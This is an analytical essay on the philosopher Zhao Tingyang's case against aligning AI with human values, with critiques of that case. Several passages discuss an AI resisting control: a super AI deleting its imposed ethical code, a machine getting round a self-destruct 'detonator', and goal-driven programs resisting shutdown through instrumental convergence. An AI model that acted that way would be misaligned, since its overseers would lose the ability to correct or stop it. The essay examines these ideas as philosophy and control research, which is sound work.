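# Zhao Tingyang's argument against aligning AI with human values

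## Zhao Tingyang and the idea of aligning AI with human values

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, argues that it would be dangerous to teach human values to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability. He sees human values as selfish and says they set people against one another, so a machine that learned them would learn the hostility too. Much AI safety research, by contrast, is meant to make AI systems share, or at least respect, human values.

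### Zhao's career and tianxia

Born in Guangdong in 1961, Zhao studied at Renmin University and then at the Academy, where he is now a professor in the Institute of Philosophy. According to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Zhao Tingyang* page, he was a visiting lecturer at Harvard in the spring of 2013. Most of his books are on political philosophy, ethics and ontology (the study of what exists), and he turned to AI late. He is highly regarded in China. In *The Bostrom of China?*, a 2018 issue of his newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, Jeffrey Ding quotes a professor of political philosophy who called Zhao "a very influential and insightful philosopher". Chinese state media have described Zhao as having no party affiliation and supporting the leadership of the Communist Party.

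He made his name with tianxia (天下), an old term that means "all under heaven". In imperial China it meant the lands that heaven had assigned to the Chinese sovereign and, more loosely, the whole mortal world. Zhao's book *The Tianxia System* (2005) used the term to propose a world order with no outsiders. The Berggruen Institute's *Tingyang Zhao* page presents the theory as an attempt to get past Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" and as an alternative to Immanuel Kant's plan for perpetual peace.

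Zhao gives this order three constitutional ideas. The first is that the political unit is the whole world, so no state can treat another as an outsider. The second, which Zhao calls relational rationality, is that members put reducing mutual harm ahead of increasing their own gains. The third is what he calls Confucian improvement, which allows one person's lot to improve only if everyone's does. This is stricter than what economists call a Pareto improvement, which requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses, even if the whole gain goes to one rich man.

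The old tianxia rested on the moral authority of heaven, which Zhao's new version lacks. Daniel Bashir, writing about the philosopher Yuk Hui, describes the old tianxia as an order in which government was legitimate because it agreed with the cosmos, and he doubts that this can work for people who no longer recognise heaven as a moral power. He adds that under such an order, the question of whose values a technology should follow might not have come up in the same way. Zhao replaces heaven with a global constitution and a political system strong enough to enforce it. He wants that system partly because he thinks nothing weaker could hold back a dangerous technology.

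### What alignment could aim at

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six candidates for what exactly the system should fit, ranging from instructions to values. Bashir objects that the list starts from liberal-democratic categories. Four targets are enough for discussing Zhao's argument, and an ordinary request can show how they differ.

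Suppose a woman has had a loud party. Her neighbour sends a complaint, and she says to her AI assistant: "Answer him for me."

- An assistant aligned with her instructions writes an answer and sends it. She asked for nothing more, and any civil reply will do.
- An assistant aligned with her preferences looks at which drafts she has picked in the past. She likes them short and breezy, so the neighbour gets two cheerful lines.
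- An assistant aligned with her actual values, meaning what people in fact want and reward, as their conduct shows, has more to go on. In years of messages she has wanted to win her quarrels, and her friends have applauded the sharpest replies. The neighbour gets a letter that puts him in the wrong.
- An assistant aligned with her ideals, the standards by which people judge and restrain their own wants, writes an apology. She believes that anyone who keeps a street awake owes one, and she would say so at once if the party had been his.

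Developers often collect preferences because it is easy to show someone two answers and ask which is better. But these preferences may not amount to values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a blog post about an article of the same name, Ou (2026) reports the objection that mainstream alignment work relies too heavily on preferences and treats them as a sufficient expression of human values.

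Some writers would rather choose a principle and align the machine with that. Gan and Peng (2025), in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The Target of AI Value Alignment"), prefer values on which all humanity agrees to those of the single user or the user's community. From these they pick one, which they call natural justice and define using game theory. A player treats all games of a similar structure, whoever the other players are, as rounds of a single endless game. He cooperates in the first round, and after that he rewards or punishes others for what they do. If he cheated in the previous round, he corrects his behaviour. The woman with the loud party caused the trouble, so the neighbour would get his apology on this principle too.

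Zhao's warning applies most clearly to an assistant that has learned to win quarrels. But his phrase "human values" covers both what people reward and the standards they hold up as right, and his argument is much easier to accept about the rewards than about the standards.

### What makes someone human

Zhao's low opinion of human values accompanies an account of what a human being is, which he gives in a chapter published in English in 2021. He begins with two traditions. The Greek tradition defines the human being as a rational soul, naming a kind of thing (a soul) and the feature that distinguishes it from others of that kind (rationality). Zhao reads Confucius as defining human beings by their relationships instead, so that an organism is fully human if and only if it recognises other people as human.

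This is circular, since one seems to need the idea of a human before one can recognise anybody as human. Zhao accepts this and compares the method with modern axiomatic systems in mathematics, where the basic terms have no separate definitions (in geometry, "point" and "line" get their meaning from the axioms that connect them). He also sees a relational definition in Alan Turing's test, where a machine counts as intelligent if the people who converse with it take it for a human.

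Zhao argues that reason alone does not distinguish humans from animals, because animals also have some reason and in certain respects do better. They avoid risks more reliably and rank their wants more consistently, while greedy humans end up like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal heaps of hay. Zhao admits that he has no perfect definition of the human and settles on two features. One is *ren* (仁), usually translated as humaneness, which he explains as seeing other humans as human. The other is self-awareness, the ability to reflect rationally on one's own actions, values and thoughts.

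Zhao contrasts his view with the "self-defined human" of modern Western philosophy, a person who decides what to be without owing anything to God, nature, history or the opinion of others. He credits this idea with many benefits, including mass education, and regards gene editing and AI as its logical conclusion. But he thinks self-defined people have no way to be reasonable together. Each can work out what is best for himself, but the results do not add up to what is best for everyone. This is why he is interested in a political order built on relations.

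*What's left for us after AI?* (Bertrand, 2026), an essay for general readers, draws the contrast between the traditions more sharply. Bertrand writes that people in the West assume intelligence is a key part of what makes them human, so they see a superior intelligence as a rival for their place. Chinese thought, he says, never put intelligence at the core. This is about half right for Zhao. *Ren* has nothing to do with being clever, but rational reflection on oneself is close to what the Greeks meant by reason, and Zhao is frightened of a machine that acquires it.

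There is also some tension within Zhao's account. Self-awareness does not guarantee decency, since people can reflect on their goals and still pursue bad ones, and Zhao counts the development of AI as one case of using rational means for an irrational end. *Ren*, by contrast, is a standard that people meet when they treat a stranger as one of themselves and fail when they make an enemy of him. So at least one human value, on Zhao's own definition, works against the hostility he fears a machine would learn from us.

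### The texts

Zhao's writing and speaking on AI runs from 2018 to the present.

- 2018: a long essay on the near and distant risks of AI, up to and including superintelligence, which Ding translated into English.
- 2019: a paper of eight pages in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, places the danger of AI in self-awareness and not in ability. The journal lists the paper among its most cited.
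- 2020 and 2021: the chapter with the account of the human being. It grew out of meetings between philosophers and AI scientists that the Berggruen Institute's China Center had organised since late 2017. The press release for the Chinese volume of March 2020, the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, translates Zhao's title as *The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble*. The English version followed in 2021.
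- 2022: a short book in ten chapters, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的神话或悲歌), about an AI that is both superior to humans and self-aware.
- 2025: a lecture in June at the Fangtang Forum of Tsinghua University, in which Zhao attacks alignment by name. The news site *The Paper* ran an edited transcript on 4 July under the title *The Ethical and Thinking Limits of AI* (人工智能的伦理与思维之限).
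- 2026: a filmed interview with the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. The September notice for it, 新浪财经's *光明日报专访赵汀阳* (2026) (on the finance site of the Chinese portal Sina), has Zhao remarking that this time the wolf of the fable really has come. It also mentions two key abilities that AI, in his view, still lacks.

Zhao also wrote the essay *Thinking on Behalf of AI* (替人工智能着想). The perspective in its title is unusual for someone so worried about AI.

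### Zhao's readers in English

Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the 2018 essay. He thought it important enough to fill a whole issue of the newsletter, and he hoped it would end the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. The Bostrom in his title is Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the subject respectable, and who directed the Oxford institute where Ding was then working as a graduate student. The comparison is fair in that both men treat superintelligence as a threat to human existence, but it fits Zhao's conclusion less well. Bostrom worried mainly about a machine indifferent to what people value, and much of his book is about how people might load the right values into it, a step Zhao warns against.

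Xuejian Zhou reviewed the 2022 book for English-language scholars in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhou addresses the suspicion that Chinese philosophy may struggle with the questions AI raises, and presents the book as a fresh perspective on them. The review mainly explains the book to people interested in Chinese philosophy, so an engineer who trains language models would be unlikely to come across it.

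Zhao shares this obscurity with his colleagues. Bing Song, who edited the volume containing Zhao's chapter, wrote in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that few if any of the Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI had reached Western-language media. Her survey also shows that Zhao differs sharply from many of his peers. She finds much less panic about AI in China than in the West, and reports that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will exceed human intelligence at all. Zhao does share a view that Song says is common among them, that humans "may be the crux of the problem" and should examine their own conduct first.

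A Substack essay from 2026, which the forum user nfultz (2026) quoted at length that April, makes a stronger claim about the silence. Its author writes that the English-language literature on alignment and AI ethics did not cite, rebut or even name Zhao between late 2022 and 2025, when he was developing his critique of alignment. None of the English pieces above clearly refutes this. Ding's newsletter is too early, Bertrand's essay is too late, and Zhou's review belongs to the literature on Chinese philosophy, although a reader who counts philosophy of AI as AI ethics could fairly call it an exception. Still, a single footnote would make "no citations" false, and the passage nfultz quotes does not describe a search. It is safer to say that Zhao has had very little attention from the people he is criticising.

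Forum users who discussed Zhao mostly expressed scorn for alignment research. One user, Architeuthis, also criticized Zhao, objecting that his claim that alignment will make AI evil because people are evil comes too close to saying that people deserve to lose their power. This reading is hard to sustain, because Zhao wants to ban self-aware superintelligence so that humans stay in charge. The suspicion would be better directed at the world authority that would have to enforce the ban.

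Zhao's critique began before late 2022, the date the Substack author gives. In the abstract of his 2019 paper, Zhao had already written that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because, he argued, all hostilities rest on human desires and values.

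## The writings of 2018 to 2022: a self-aware machine that learns human desires

In his writings up to 2022, Zhao holds that a machine, however capable, becomes a mortal threat only once it is self-aware, by which he means that it can reflect on its own rules and so change them. The threat is greatest if the machine also learns human desires and values, which he had described in 2019 as the source of all hostilities.

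### Ability and self-awareness

Zhao thinks that people who fear AI because it keeps outperforming them are afraid of the wrong thing. Every machine outdoes people at its own job, which is why people build it. He calls AlphaGo Zero, a program that can beat any human at the board game Go, only an interesting robot. A robot that could do many kinds of work would just be a new source of labour. He claims that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.

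Zhao accepts that machines without self-awareness can do damage, though in the cases discussed here the harm comes from people. Ding lists four near-term worries in the 2018 essay, none of which requires a self-aware machine: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the alienation of people from one another, and AI weapons. In the 2021 chapter, Zhao expects the unemployment to pass, as it did after earlier technical revolutions. He is more afraid that people will lose interest in each other once machines supply everything they need. He also imagines a privileged class that keeps longer life and higher intelligence for itself, and thinks wars over such goods might destroy humanity before any super AI could.

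A self-aware machine could do harm of its own accord. Zhao compares its makers with the God of the creation myth, who could safely give humans free will because he remained infinitely stronger than they were, whereas humans would be giving it to something stronger than themselves. Zhou explains that the "myth" in the title of the 2022 book is the rise of this machine and the "elegy" is for humanity. Zhao calls the machine a super-Turing machine because, unlike an ordinary computer (a Turing machine), it could rewrite its own programs. It could also rewrite society's norms to suit itself.

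Zhao's case for fearing self-awareness as such is weak. He says humans are the most wicked creatures on earth because free will and self-awareness make them capable of every possible evil deed. But these faculties also make them capable of every possible good one, so by the same reasoning they would be the kindest. Self-awareness expands what a creature can do, and its desires and values then determine what it does. This is why Zhao cares so much about where a machine would get its desires and values.

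It is also doubtful that humans can control every machine that lacks self-awareness. Many AI safety researchers accept instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek survival and resources as means to those goals. A program that plans towards a fixed goal may predict that it will fail if somebody switches it off. To do this, it needs a model of the world that includes itself, but it never has to question the goal. A machine that cannot question its goal might even be harder to stop than one that can.

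### The comparison with Gödel

Zhao does not expect computers to become self-aware just by getting better. He distinguishes a technological upgrade, which improves what a thing can do, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a more advanced type of being. He says many fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection without an existential upgrade. By the same reasoning, faster chips and better algorithms would only produce a better computer. He thinks scientists would probably have to implant the capacity for self-awareness.

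Fish are an awkward example because some were our ancestors, and they evolved into a self-aware animal without any scientist implanting anything. Zhao reasonably calls the existential upgrade of a species an enigma, but the one known case counts against the need for a designer.

The term "existential upgrade" is also ambiguous. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (roughly, "Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"), cites a definition by which a technology or institution brings an existential upgrade if it opens up a new way of life. AI could do that for people without becoming a being of any kind. Yang finds "upgrade" too gradual a word for superintelligence and prefers "leap", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith.

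To explain why a computer cannot make this change unaided, Zhao turns to the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of a suitable kind, if it contains enough arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. He gave every formula a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence G for which the system proves

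G ↔ ¬Provable(⌜G⌝)

where ⌜G⌝ is the number of G. In words, G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system is consistent it cannot prove G, and so G is true.

Zhao concludes from this that a mathematical system can produce theorems forever without producing one that reflects on the system. Gödel had to impose this reflection from outside. Zhao argues that a computer is inert in the same way, since it follows its rules but cannot reflect on them.

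But Gödel added nothing to arithmetic, since G was already one of its sentences. A program that printed every possible sentence in order of length would eventually print G. Zhao could correctly reply that printing G is not the same as understanding it, but then the obstacle is understanding, which Gödel's theorem is not about. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had an ordinary computer check a proof of the theorem.

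A program can also read and rewrite its own rules, because computers store programs in the same memory as data. The processor's rules stay fixed, but so do the laws of physics that govern a human brain. If fixed rules at that level prevented self-awareness, people could not be self-aware either. Wang and Ma likewise argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that the supposed bottlenecks of AI are solvable in principle.

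Zhao's argument is stronger when he turns to language. People can write a dictionary of English in English, or a grammar of Chinese in Chinese. Anyone who has a language that can describe itself can think about anything, including thought itself. This is why he finds it significant that the Turing test is a conversation, and why he fears a machine that invents its own all-purpose language, which it could use to redefine every program there is.

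Qin Zizhong (2022), in *Mind and Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes two conditions for self-awareness from Zhao's 2019 paper: a mind must be able to express everything and to take itself as an object of thought. Qin broadly accepts both, and thinks computer languages already meet the first. But he objects that Zhao doesn't describe how a machine could come to reflect on itself, or how to test whether it had.

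So Qin devises a test where an AI forest ranger chooses between actions. Each action earns points for the task and loses points for damage to the ranger. A ranger fails if it always takes the most points for the task, even when this wrecks its own program. At a later step, one action earns 5 points with no damage, while another earns 8 and loses 3 for damage. The totals are equal, so a ranger that has learned without supervision to pick the safe action shows, in Qin's view, some awareness of its own worth. Qin offers this only as a simplified example, but it doesn't test for what Zhao fears, since a program could learn to avoid damage without ever examining one of its rules.

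### Giving a machine human ethics

In the 2021 chapter, Zhao also discusses the proposal that a machine should learn human values, or that its makers should install a code of ethics that makes it fond of people. He calls the hope for such a companion a fairy tale, like the friendly animals in cartoons. He says that selfish desires and emotions drive people to do evil, and that people then use their values to justify treating others as enemies.

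Zhao sees three difficulties. People hold conflicting values, so somebody must choose which ones the machine learns, and the machine will then oppose or despise everyone who holds different ones. A machine with emotions and values would probably also make human conflicts worse. And if a super AI were given a code that served only humans and restricted its freedom, it would treat the code as a virus and delete it.

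The objection about deletion is hard to reconcile with the other two. If a super AI can delete whatever values its makers gave it, it can also delete the hostile ones, and learning from humans would do no lasting harm. Zhao could answer that the machine would delete only the restraints and keep the desires, because they serve it. That is plausible if the machine already has interests of its own, but he does not explain where those interests come from. He assumes that self-awareness brings them, yet he also hopes that a super AI, if one appears, will have no desires, emotions or values.

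This hope draws on the Daoist Zhuangzi's phrase "I have lost myself", in which Zhao takes the lost self to be a person's preferences and prejudices. He thinks a mind without preferences is unlikely to form evil intentions. But such a mind probably wouldn't do anything useful either, since even a Go program has to prefer winning to losing.

Zhao's other illustration is the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who terrorises heaven and stops being a danger only when he attains Buddhahood. Zhao concludes that it would be reckless to create our own Monkey King. But the Monkey King attains Buddhahood by escorting a monk on a long pilgrimage, wearing a band that tightens around his head when the monk recites a spell. One could equally read the novel as a story about teaching values to a dangerous being, with a way to control him in the early years.

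### Why developers would build it anyway

According to Zhao, people would build a super AI despite the danger because individual rationality does not add up to collective rationality, a failing he also finds in self-defined people. He mentions the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. A race between two AI developers, A and B, can have the same structure. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Zhao. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

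| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Zhao infers that all existing forms of public choice, including democracy, are inadequate for reaching collective rationality. The example does not support this. If the two developers could vote on a binding rule against racing, both would vote for it, because 3 is better than 1. They fail in the example because each chooses alone and nothing binds the other.

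The example also depends on what the developers believe. If both are certain that racing would produce a machine that destroys them, winning is worth nothing, and each has a selfish reason to hold back. The dilemma returns if they doubt the danger, or if each thinks that only he could control the machine. So persuading developers that Zhao is right about the danger would achieve part of what he wants from a world government.

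### Zhao's remedies

Zhao's first remedy is a nearly unlimited supply of energy, from highly efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that humans and a super AI would not have to compete for it. This would remove one motive for conflict, though a machine whose projects kept growing could use up any real supply. Zhao himself gives a stronger reason for doubt, which is that some goods, including power, are worth having only because others lack them. A machine and its makers could still fight over who was in charge, however much energy they had.

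He would also build in a self-destruct mechanism, which he calls a Gödelian Program Detonator. It would go off if the machine tried to alter or delete its programming, including the detonator itself. Zhao calls this a philosophical fancy that science would have to realise. He hopes the machine could not get round it, on the grounds that every system has loopholes it cannot resolve. But Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, and a machine may be able to delete a piece of code without proving anything about it. In practice, the detonator would also have to tell forbidden changes from ordinary ones, because AI systems learn by changing themselves.

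Zhao admits that a machine able to reflect might find a way around the mechanism, or might go mad and destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for survival. Yang expects the mechanism to fail and would prefer a superintelligence that shuts itself down when people ask because it regards humanity as its highest end. But somebody would have to give the machine that value, and Zhao thinks it would delete any such value.

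Zhao considers prohibition the only sure method. He argues that people should not build an all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection, and should keep AI's intelligence flawed so that they can control it. He proposes that tianxia enforce the ban, since it would have the power to stop risky projects anywhere.

Such an authority could in principle deter the two developers from racing. If it always caught a developer who raced, any fine above 2 would make holding back the better choice. If it caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed 8. So the ban depends heavily on inspection. Inspectors can count chips or measure electricity use, but they would also need to recognize self-awareness, and there is no agreed test for it.

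Setting up the authority would be harder still, because rival states would have to give up power to it before it could protect any of them from the others. They might agree to be bound if everyone else were bound too, as the two developers would, but each would have to trust the rest to keep their word. The authority would also control both technology and political power, and Zhao warns elsewhere in the chapter that ethical criticism has no effect when these unite with capital. He concedes that humans do not yet have the kind of politics he is asking for.

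Wang and Ma are more hopeful. They draw on evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live in harmony. If they are right, a ban might be unnecessary, but Zhao would ask what happens when the stronger party no longer gains from cooperating.

### What has changed since Zhao wrote

In the 2021 chapter Zhao wrote that no machine had yet passed the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the test in which a judge exchanged written messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had to say which was the person. According to Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

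This out-of-date fact matters to Zhao's argument because he had suggested that Turing may have seen language ability as equivalent to the capacity for self-awareness. If they are equivalent, GPT-4.5 may already be self-aware, although nobody deliberately implanted the capacity. It is much more likely that they are not, which makes conversation a poor warning sign of self-awareness. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did slightly worse on the test, so the result must depend a good deal on manner. Qin had already objected that the test rewards skill at fooling the judge and cannot detect self-awareness.

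Zhao also wrote that AI could not create, because it could not invent new rules. He predicted that it would one day answer questions such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, but he said this would be mere computation on problems to which humans had already contributed the thinking. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

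Zhao's prediction was right, but "mere computation" no longer seems a good description. Humans had not found the proofs, though they had thought about both problems. Zhao could say that a proof only follows the rules of mathematics, but so does every human proof. AI has also now invented rules, in the form of algorithms. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), discusses AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. According to the mathematician David Harvey's note on the multiplication algorithm (October 2026), experts had widely believed that nobody could beat that figure. Zhao can still say that AI has not reflected on the rules by which it operates and replaced them, but then he is using "creativity" to mean self-awareness.

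Jiang (2019), writing in the same journal and year as Zhao, insisted that one must separate intelligence from consciousness before discussing whether AI has either. The systems of 2026 show why, because they hold conversations and prove theorems, yet there is no clear evidence that they are self-aware in Zhao's sense. This supports Zhao's claim that ability and self-awareness differ, and that a machine can far surpass people at a task without turning against them.

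Zhao expected fluent language and creativity to come with self-awareness, so that people would have some warning of a dangerous machine. Machines now have both abilities without self-awareness, as far as anyone can tell, and this weakens the rest of his case. A ban on self-aware machines would allow today's most capable systems, which would be safe only if Zhao is right that people can control anything that is not self-aware.

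## The 2025 lecture: human values as a dangerous target

On 23 June 2025, the 113th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth, Tsinghua University's Fangtang Forum discussed what its organisers called the ethical singularity of the AI age. The first speaker, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao (姚期智), said that work on alignment was urgent and described two approaches. Researchers could use game theory to bring an AI's behaviour into line with what people think, putting human interests first. Yao thought the surer approach was to design systems whose every step is provably safe, and to agree to build nothing else.

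Zhao opened his talk by asking whether AI needs to align with people at all. Li (2025), who covered the forum for *China Youth Daily*, reports that the audience laughed when Zhao then said that humans had done all the bad things on earth, and that no other living thing had done anything bad beyond its biological needs.

In the paragraph that nfultz quotes from the printed transcript, Zhao says that aligning AI with human nature and values carries a risk of "human species suicide". He calls human nature selfish, greedy and cruel, and thinks it no accident that almost all religions demand the restraint of desire. AI lacks the selfish genes of carbon-based life, so he considers it closer than people are to the legendary being that is good by nature, but he thinks it may well become dangerous by imitating us. Zhao is defending AI here, which fits the title of his essay *Thinking on Behalf of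 AI*.

In his earlier writings, Zhao saw the danger mainly in AI becoming self-aware, and thought human values would make it worse. In the lecture, his main concern is human values, though self-awareness remains in the background. He warns that AI may become a dangerous "subject" and remarks that people want AI to have superhuman powers but fear what it will do once it is self-aware.

Zhao also told the forum that a code of AI ethics would not help. He said people often forget their principles when they see a profit, and he saw no reason to expect ethics to restrain AI when it cannot reliably restrain people. His concern is whether people can keep control. He thinks they can for now, because they understand both themselves and the machine. He expects them to lose this advantage once AI far surpasses them in some abilities, and he thinks nobody can know how people and AI will get on after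 that. He allowed that one kind of alignment, which he calls intelligence alignment, is less dangerous. The name suggests aligning how a machine thinks but not its goals.

### The argument in steps

If one adds the point about conflicting values from Zhao's 2021 chapter, the argument of the lecture runs roughly like this:

1. Alignment gives an AI people's actual values.
2. These values are selfish, greedy and cruel, and they conflict.
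3. A superintelligence that held them would endanger humanity.
4. An AI has no selfish genes, so it has no such motives of its own.
5. Therefore alignment adds the danger that its supporters want to remove.

Zhao's conclusion depends on step 4. If a superintelligence with no human values would be just as dangerous for some other reason, the first three steps could all be true and alignment might still be the better choice, because a machine that had picked up human greed would probably have picked up some human kindness too. The argument therefore works only if the machine is fairly harmless before anyone aligns it. Whether real AI systems start out that way depends on how developers make them.

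Step 4 also fits badly with his dismissal of AI ethics. On Zhao's account, ethics fails to restrain people because they see something to gain by breaking its rules. A machine with no selfish motives would see no such gain, so ethics might work better on it than on us. Zhao could reply that the machine will pick up temptation along with human values, but that is a reason to be careful about which values to teach it.

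His remark about other living things raises a similar problem. Foxes have selfish genes too, so if they do nothing bad, selfish genes can't be enough to explain why people do bad things.

### Actual values and ideals

Zhao supports step 2 by arguing that if nearly every religion tells people to restrain their desires, the desires must be dangerous. But the wish to restrain them is also human. Someone who keeps a fast wants to eat but believes he shouldn't. We can learn something about his actual values from his hunger and about his ideals from his fast, but Zhao counts only the hunger as human nature.

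Steps 1 and 2 are both plausible only if "human values" means something different in each. If the phrase means ideals, step 2 is mostly false, since few people consider greed or cruelty ideals. If it means actual values, step 2 is much more plausible, but step 1 becomes doubtful, because a developer who wants an honest assistant isn't asking for one that lies as often as people do. So the argument works only if developers who try to teach ideals end up teaching actual values.

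AI systems might learn values from what people do rather than what they profess. People praise modesty but reward boasting, so a machine that learns from the rewards will learn to boast. Zhao's remark about profit supports the same concern: if people drop an ideal whenever it costs them money, a machine that learns from their behavior may reasonably treat the ideal as something they care little about. This is a good reason to worry about how developers teach values, but it doesn't show that no method could work.

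Zhao could also say that ideals are dangerous. People have burned heretics to save souls, and selfishness explains only part of that. He argued in 2021 that people use their values to justify treating others as enemies, and this applies to high ideals at least as much as to greed. This is probably his best reply, but he can't use it against every ideal, because he holds some himself, including *ren* and tianxia. If human nature were entirely selfish, it would be hard to explain why anyone found these ideals attractive. If people can hold them, developers can at least try to teach them to a machine.

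Zhao might answer that tianxia could enforce its rules and so doesn't depend on goodwill, whereas nobody could enforce anything against a superintelligence. That is a fair worry about control, but it would apply equally if human values were admirable.

There is another gap between steps 1 and 3, because a machine can know about a value without adopting it. *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”*, a 2023 piece by Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University, gives an example. Someone tells an AI to fill a sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard. To refuse, the AI must understand that the person's purpose is dangerous. It must also understand that filling a box labelled "poison" with cockroach pills is fine. Liu thinks it is impossible, and dangerous, to teach an AI about good intentions without teaching it about bad ones.

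The example also counts against Zhao's idea of an innocent machine. According to Li, Zhao holds that AI should be safe if people don't incite it to crime. But some people will incite it, and an AI that knew nothing of malice would fill the sugar bottle.

Zhao's earlier writings suggest a reply. A self-aware machine could rewrite its own rules, so it could adopt any value it had heard of, including bad ones. This is possible, but the machine would have heard of generosity from the same people, so Zhao would still have to explain why it would choose greed.

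### Mencius and Xunzi

When Zhao compares AI to a being that is good by nature, he alludes to an old dispute in Chinese philosophy. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, held that human nature is good. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not because they hoped to win the parents' favour or a good name. He compared such feelings to sprouts that grow into virtues if people look after them. He compared bad people to a mountain near a city that had once been covered in trees, but had been stripped by years of axes and grazing cattle until visitors supposed that nothing had ever grown there.

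Xunzi, who lived in the following century, held that human nature is bad. People are born wanting profit and envying others, and if they follow these feelings they end up fighting. They become good through deliberate effort, as a carpenter steams crooked wood and presses it straight. Xunzi's word for this effort, *wei* (伪), can also mean "artificial". He thought that the ancient kings had invented rituals and rules to keep people's desires within limits, and that with enough training an ordinary person could become a sage.

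Zhao's view of people in the lecture is much closer to Xunzi's. But Xunzi's view leads naturally to a kind of alignment. If people have bad desires and good rules, they should teach the machine the rules. On Mencius's view, step 2 is wrong, because people's conduct often reflects what has happened to their nature rather than the nature itself. A developer who followed Mencius would try to give the machine something like the pity for the child, and would have the hard job of telling healthy sprouts from damaged ones.

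Zhao's best answer to Xunzi is that a superintelligence might be powerful enough to refuse such training. Xunzi's teachers were training people who were no stronger than themselves and who had to go on living in the same society. But this again supports Zhao's point about control more than his claim about values.

Neither Mencius nor Xunzi would have called a machine good just because it lacked selfish desires. Mencius would want to know whether it felt anything for the child at the well, because a machine that wanted nothing might let the child fall. Xunzi would want to know who had trained it.

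Later that morning at the forum, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed that it is wrong to align AI to humans alone. But he imagined people telling a superintelligence that it must protect them because they created it. The machine replies that it sees them as they see ants, and asks why it should protect them when they have never protected ants. A machine could reason this way without being greedy or cruel. Zeng also thinks a superintelligence might be extremely altruistic, but its lack of genes is not enough to infer that.

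### Disagreement without selfishness

Step 2 also includes the objection that human values conflict. This is a separate objection because unselfish people disagree too. In an invented example, a hospital's AI knows that an old woman is dying, and her three children have to tell it what to do. It could tell her now, wait until she asks, or leave the decision to her doctor. The children rank these options as follows.

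| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daughter** | Tell her now | Leave it to the doctor | Wait |
| **Elder son** | Leave it to the doctor | Wait | Tell her now |
| **Younger son** | Wait | Tell her now | Leave it to the doctor |

The daughter and the younger son prefer telling her now to leaving it to the doctor, so telling her wins by two votes to one. The daughter and the elder son prefer the doctor to waiting, so the doctor wins by two to one. But both sons prefer waiting to telling her, so waiting wins by two to one, and each option loses to one of the others.

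All three children love their mother and none of them is being selfish, but whatever the AI does, two of them would have preferred the same alternative. If the family votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They are uncommon in a group this small, since only 12 of the 216 ways three people can rank three options produce a cycle. But changing the voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does, that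 its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's preferences always prevail.

So developers can't align an AI with "what people want" until somebody has decided how to combine what different people want. Wang Huanchao, a researcher at Tencent's research institute, stresses this point in an essay that calls value alignment a pseudo-concept. He writes that humanity has no elected spokesperson and that a few private companies are acting as its "ghostwriters". He also cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values can't be measured on a common scale. If Berlin is right, even one person can face a conflict between values that no calculation will settle.

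Wang would replace alignment with public deliberation, in which everyone affected takes part and the goal stays open to revision. He also wants companies to disclose who drafted their models' values and how they settle conflicts between those values. Deliberation might help the three children, because the elder son could hear his sister's reasons and change his mind, which would end the cycle. But if he didn't, they would still need a way to decide.

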